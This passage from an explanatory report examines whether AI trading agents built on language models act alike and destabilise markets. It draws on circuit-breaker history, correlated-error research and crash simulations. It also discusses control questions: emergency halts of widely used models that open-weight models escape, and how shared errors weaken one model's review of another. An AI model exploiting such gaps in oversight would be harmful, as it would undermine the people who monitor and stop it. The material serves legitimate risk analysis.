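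The memo also draws on lessons from financial markets. The proposed automated containment is similar to a circuit breaker, and markets have tried several kinds.

### What happened when pauses multiplied

After the Flash Crash, US exchanges introduced pauses for individual shares, and in 2012 the SEC approved a fuller version known as limit up–limit down. The rule sets a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes and forbids trades outside it. For most large companies' shares, the band is 5% either way during most of the day, so a share that has averaged $100 cannot trade at a penny. If the best offer to sell stays at the lower limit for 15 seconds, or the best offer to buy stays at the upper limit for 15 seconds, all exchanges pause trading in that share for five minutes.

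The rule's hardest early test came on the morning of 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after heavy losses in China. In a research note that December, SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded products. Most of the halts were in exchange-traded funds. The S&P 500 was down about 5% at its lowest point, but the iShares Core S&P 500 ETF, one of the largest funds that track it, briefly traded about 26% below its previous close.

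The halts probably contributed to such gaps. As in 2010, market makers struggled to value the funds. They also could not easily limit their risk by trading the shares the funds held, because some of those shares had stopped trading and others had not yet opened. Many market makers therefore quoted very cautious prices or none. A fund could resume trading with few buyers, hit its price limit and halt again. Some halts interrupted recoveries, because the limits also apply to rising prices.

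The rule prevented a repeat of the penny trades, though nobody knows how the morning would have gone without it. But pausing one security took away a price that traders needed to value others. A market-wide circuit breaker would have paused everything together, but it required a 7% fall in the S&P 500. The exchanges later changed their procedures for reopening a paused share. The five-second pause of 2010, which covered the whole E-mini market and ended with an auction, seems to have worked, although it did not prevent the crisis in individual shares. For AI agents, the two cases suggest that a pause should cover all the systems that depend on one another and come with a plan for restarting them.

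### What other settings lack

AI agents that trade shares are subject to these safeguards because their orders go through the same exchanges as everyone else's, but most other settings where AI agents operate have no equivalent.

| Task | US share and futures markets | AI agents in most other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Stop everyone | An exchange can halt its platform, and shared rules extend a pause to other exchanges | Agents act through many companies' systems, with no common switch |
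| Decide when to stop | Everyone can see the same prices | No agreed measure shows that joint behaviour has gone wrong |
| Undo the damage | Exchanges can cancel clearly erroneous trades | Nobody can reliably recall a sent email or leaked data |
| Trace an action | Records link orders to accounts | Standard agent IDs are still a proposal |

Payments fall somewhere in between, since banks can block or reverse some transfers. But Business Quarter reports that the Bank of England sees unresolved questions about liability and compensation when an automated transaction goes wrong. In 2010, traders could not know which trades the exchanges would cancel, which suggests that rules on liability and compensation should be settled in advance.

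Outside finance, the closest equivalent to an exchange may be the company that runs a widely used model. If most agents run on a few models, a few companies could stop most of them, so homogeneity would make an emergency halt easier as well as more likely to be needed. But halting a model would also cut off every agent using it for useful work, and it would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

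## Do agents built on language models act alike, and does that destabilise markets?

Agents built on language models often make the same choice when they receive the same information, even when different companies built the models. In simulated markets, this moves prices closer to an asset's true value when the information is good and further from it when the information is bad. The deepest falls in these simulations also depend on how the agents sell, especially how many sell everything at once and whether anything stops them.

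The Information reported that the US broker Robinhood's 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for AI agents by early July 2026. By late October, such accounts held over $250 million, about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform, according to the earnings call in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

### The correlation floor

The average of many independent guesses is usually accurate because the errors cancel out, but errors that the guessers share do not cancel. A formula gives the variance of the average error, a measure of how widely it tends to swing:

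Variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

*N* is the number of agents, σ² is the variance of one agent's error, and ρ is the average correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The formula comes from adding *N* variances of σ² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by *N*². As agents join, the first term shrinks while the second, the correlation floor, stays the same.

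Suppose σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5. The variance of the average is then 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 for ten agents and about 0.50 for a thousand. It would also be 0.50 for two independent agents, so averaging any number of these correlated agents reduces the variance no more than averaging two independent ones. In general, the limit is equivalent to 1/ρ independent agents.

### How alike seven models trade

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) estimated this floor for trading decisions. The researchers gave seven models 64 invented market situations that differed in the gap between price and true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model answered five times per situation, and the researchers averaged the answers. They then removed the part of each model's trading that the gap explained, because any good trader buys what is underpriced.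 Finally, they measured how closely the remainders matched in each of the 21 pairs of models.

The variance of a single model's remainder was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48, close to the value in the example above. Pairs of more capable models, as ranked by general tests unrelated to finance, had more strongly correlated remainders. Whether the two models came from the same company made no detectable difference to the correlation. If that holds up, buying models from several companies would reduce common responses less than one might hope.

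The evidence for it is thin. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations. The paper lists two models from each of four companies, so only three pairs can have shared a company, too few to rule out an effect. If weaker models answer more erratically, that alone would lower their measured correlation. The remainder also includes reactions to the trend and the analysts' opinions, which every model saw, so it is not purely error. Ross and colleagues accept that some of those reactions may be well reasoned.

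They next let agents trade a single asset for 100 rounds, during which its true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. The agents traded alongside a market maker and traders who bought and sold at random. With each of the three models tested, the price followed the true value more closely as agents replaced random traders. When only agents remained, the average gap between price and true value ranged from 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite to 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the more capable model of the two. Gemini did better because it placed larger orders for a given gap.

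The agents had an advantage because they received an estimate of the true value, while the random traders ignored value. Still, the result agrees with Chaboud and colleagues' finding that currency trading programs with similar strategies did no visible harm on average.

In the last experiment, every agent read the same eight comments in each round. When the comments were a neutral mixture, every order pushed the price towards the true value. When all eight said the estimate of value was 25% to 30% too high, only 42% to 68% of orders pushed the price towards the true value, depending on the model. With no random traders left, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market made up only of random traders.

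Ross and colleagues ran each version of this experiment only three times, and each version of the previous one five times. All the agents in a market used the same model, so the experiments do not show whether a mixture of models would have resisted the commentary better. Every agent also received the false claim directly, so the experiment was designed to produce a common response. Ross and colleagues compare the danger to the Flash Crash, which they attribute to algorithms with similar heuristics. But the programs of 2010 had quite different aims, and the false tweet of April 2013 is a closer match.

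### Selling into a fall

A false belief can misprice an asset without causing a crash. A crash is more likely if each sale gives other agents a reason to sell. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested this by measuring how three models trade, then simulating a market of agents that make decisions the way those models do.

Each model managed 300 shares and received the recent price, its profit or loss and, in half the cases, an unsourced headline about a regulatory investigation. When given the headline, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time and GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, nearly always the whole position.

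They differed much more when they had only prices to go on. Luna never traded. Gemini often bought after a fall, though it sometimes sold if its position was losing money. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% and its position was losing money. *Machine Spirits* (2026) also found a wide range of behaviour across models in a laboratory-style market with six agents and fifty periods. So whether models act alike depends partly on what they are reacting to.

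The simulated market ran for an hour. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. If it sold, it sold all its shares in one order. Other traders bought when the price was below the true value of $100, but they needed time to absorb heavy selling. One test began with a large sale by an outside seller, which by itself lowered the price by 9.2%, roughly the size of the fall in 2010. The table gives the average deepest fall in price.

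| Agents in the market | Safeguard | Deepest fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 9.2% |
| 400 using Luna | None | 9.2% |
| 400 using Gemini | None | 10.8% |
| 400 using a mixture of the three | None | 12.8% |
| 400 using DeepSeek | None | 17.3% |
| 400 using DeepSeek | Exchange pause | 12.9% |
| 400 using DeepSeek | Automatic halts and loss limits | 9.2% |

DeepSeek agents sold because the price had fallen, which created the same feedback loop as stop-loss orders. Faster decisions made the fall worse, and the price dropped 35.9% when the agents decided every minute. This result contradicts the popular idea that faster models would be safer in a crisis, at least when the model itself decides whether to sell.

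Mixing the models softened the fall because a third of the agents used Luna and did not sell. Mixing helped less against the false headline, which caused a drop of at least 5% in every run with 400 agents and no outside seller, whether the agents used one model or a mixture. Spreading out the agents' decisions worked better. When each agent made decisions at its own interval of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused such a drop in only 13% of runs, though 600 still did in 97%.

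Wang and Saxena also tested the exchanges' limit up–limit down rule. It never triggered a trading pause in 300 runs with the false headline. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, and the five-minute average that sets the price limits fell along with the price.

Two safeguards that work without the language model did much better. An automatic halt blocked new orders from agents for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. Loss limits capped each agent's position and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3%. Together they removed the agents' contribution to the outside crash and reduced the average fall after the headline from about 9.6% to 1.1%. But the halts also interrupted calm markets, 0.6 times an hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents.

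The loss limit has to stop the agent from trading. When Wang and Saxena instead had agents sell automatically at a 3% loss, 400 of 450 shocks led to a price collapse of more than 50%. A rule that protects one investor can be ruinous when hundreds use it, as hedge funds found in August 2007 when their risk limits forced them to sell similar holdings.

These results are for a thinly traded share, whose price falls 2.6% when about $12 million of it is sold over ten minutes. That is about as much as the 400 agents together own. In a market five times as deep, a crash required 1,500 agents, all holding the same share and using the same model. That number is about 1% of the agent accounts Robinhood had reported by September, but real accounts hold many different shares, and their owners give them different instructions.

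### Copying in the laboratory

Neither of these simulations tests for herding in the strict sense, because the agents saw news and prices but the researchers did not vary what each one privately knew. In laboratory experiments on herding, participants trade in turn, and each gets their own private clue about an asset's value and sees what earlier participants did. The experimenter can therefore tell when someone whose clue favours buying sells because the others sold.

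In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) ran classic experiments of this kind on language models and compared the results with those from people. The models relied mostly on their private information and made more rational decisions than the human participants had. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles.

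This is good evidence against the idea that language models are natural imitators, but a lack of imitation does little to stop agents from reacting the same way to the same information. In the experiments, participants received different clues, so agents that trusted their own clues made different trades. If all the agents read the same false report, trusting their own information would make their trades more alike.

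Hansen and Lee could induce the models to herd by explicitly guiding them to maximise profit. This herding was "optimal", meaning that it makes sense to follow other traders when their trades reveal more than one's own information does. Hansen and Lee think it improves market discipline but still has implications for financial stability. People who set up trading agents will probably tell them to make money, so the version of the experiment with more herding may be closer to actual use.

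### Shared opinions and automatic selling

Agents can sell together because their models produce the same opinion, or because they apply the same risk rule whatever their opinion. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, separates these two causes in a simulation of automated wealth management. The simulated agents follow rules and contain no language models, but Kohli sets the correlation between their opinions to the value that Ross and colleagues estimated. The simulation uses returns from 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022.

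Every agent forms opinions about which shares to prefer. Half also have a rule that reduces their holdings when prices become volatile, and 30% have one that halves their holdings after a 15% loss. If model use is as concentrated as consumer chatbot use, where one provider has about 80%, the agents' opinions are equivalent to those of only about two independent investors. If use were spread evenly across many providers, that number would rise to 3.5.

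Yet large falls in the whole market did not become worse as opinions became more alike. An agent that likes one share usually sells another to buy it, so shared opinions mostly move money between shares and cause crowding in individual ones. The risk rules, however, make agents reduce all their holdings at once. When agents held 5% of the market, their trades caused it to fall by at least 1.41% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. Across the levels of adoption that Kohli tried, continuous checks and immediate trading made these falls 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as when agents with the same opinions reviewed each portfolio only once a month, on different days.

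The remedies follow the same division. The table shows how each one changed the size of these severe falls.

| Remedy | Change in severe falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equally used model providers | No measurable change |
| More personalised opinions | +6% |
| Different settings for each agent's risk rules | −52% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on agents' trading when it becomes heavy | −35% |
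| The last three together | −63% |

The combined remedy had no measurable cost for clients. When Kohli replayed historical crashes with agents holding 10% of the market, the agents deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points without the remedy and 2.5 points with it. In the slower decline of 2008, they made the final low slightly shallower because they had sold early and were buying again by then.

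Variety among providers did limit the fall in the market when false information reached only one provider's users. The market fell by 1.05% when that provider was dominant and by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When the false information reached everyone, the market fell by a little over 1.2% under both arrangements.

Kohli's finding that opinions matter little for the whole market depends on what the opinions are about. If models often turned pessimistic about shares in general, they would all sell at once even without a risk rule, as they did in the test with false information. The finding also depends on keeping the risk rule separate from the model. Where the language model decides when to cut losses, choosing a different model also changes the selling rule. In Wang and Saxena's market, for example, DeepSeek's tendency to sell at a loss works much like a risk rule, and replacing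 some of the DeepSeek agents with others reduced the fall. Kohli also represents other investors only by a formula for how prices respond to trades. Real bargain hunters might soften the falls, and traders who anticipate the agents' sales might deepen them.

### Shared errors outside markets

Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, according to Wang and Saxena. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. This supports what Ross and colleagues found with far fewer models.

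If a company has one model review another's work, agreement between them is therefore less reassuring than agreement between two independent reviewers. But the 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, and it does not show how often that happens. If two models are each wrong on 10% of questions, they would both be wrong on 1% of questions if their errors were independent and on 10% if they always failed on the same ones, and the 60% figure is compatible with either.

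The models also didn't see one another's answers, and no answer changed the next question. In a market, a mistaken sale changes the price that the next agent sees, and a mistake in software that one agent writes could similarly affect another agent that builds on it. Measuring this effect would require an experiment in which agents work on something shared and some make errors that the others can correct or repeat.
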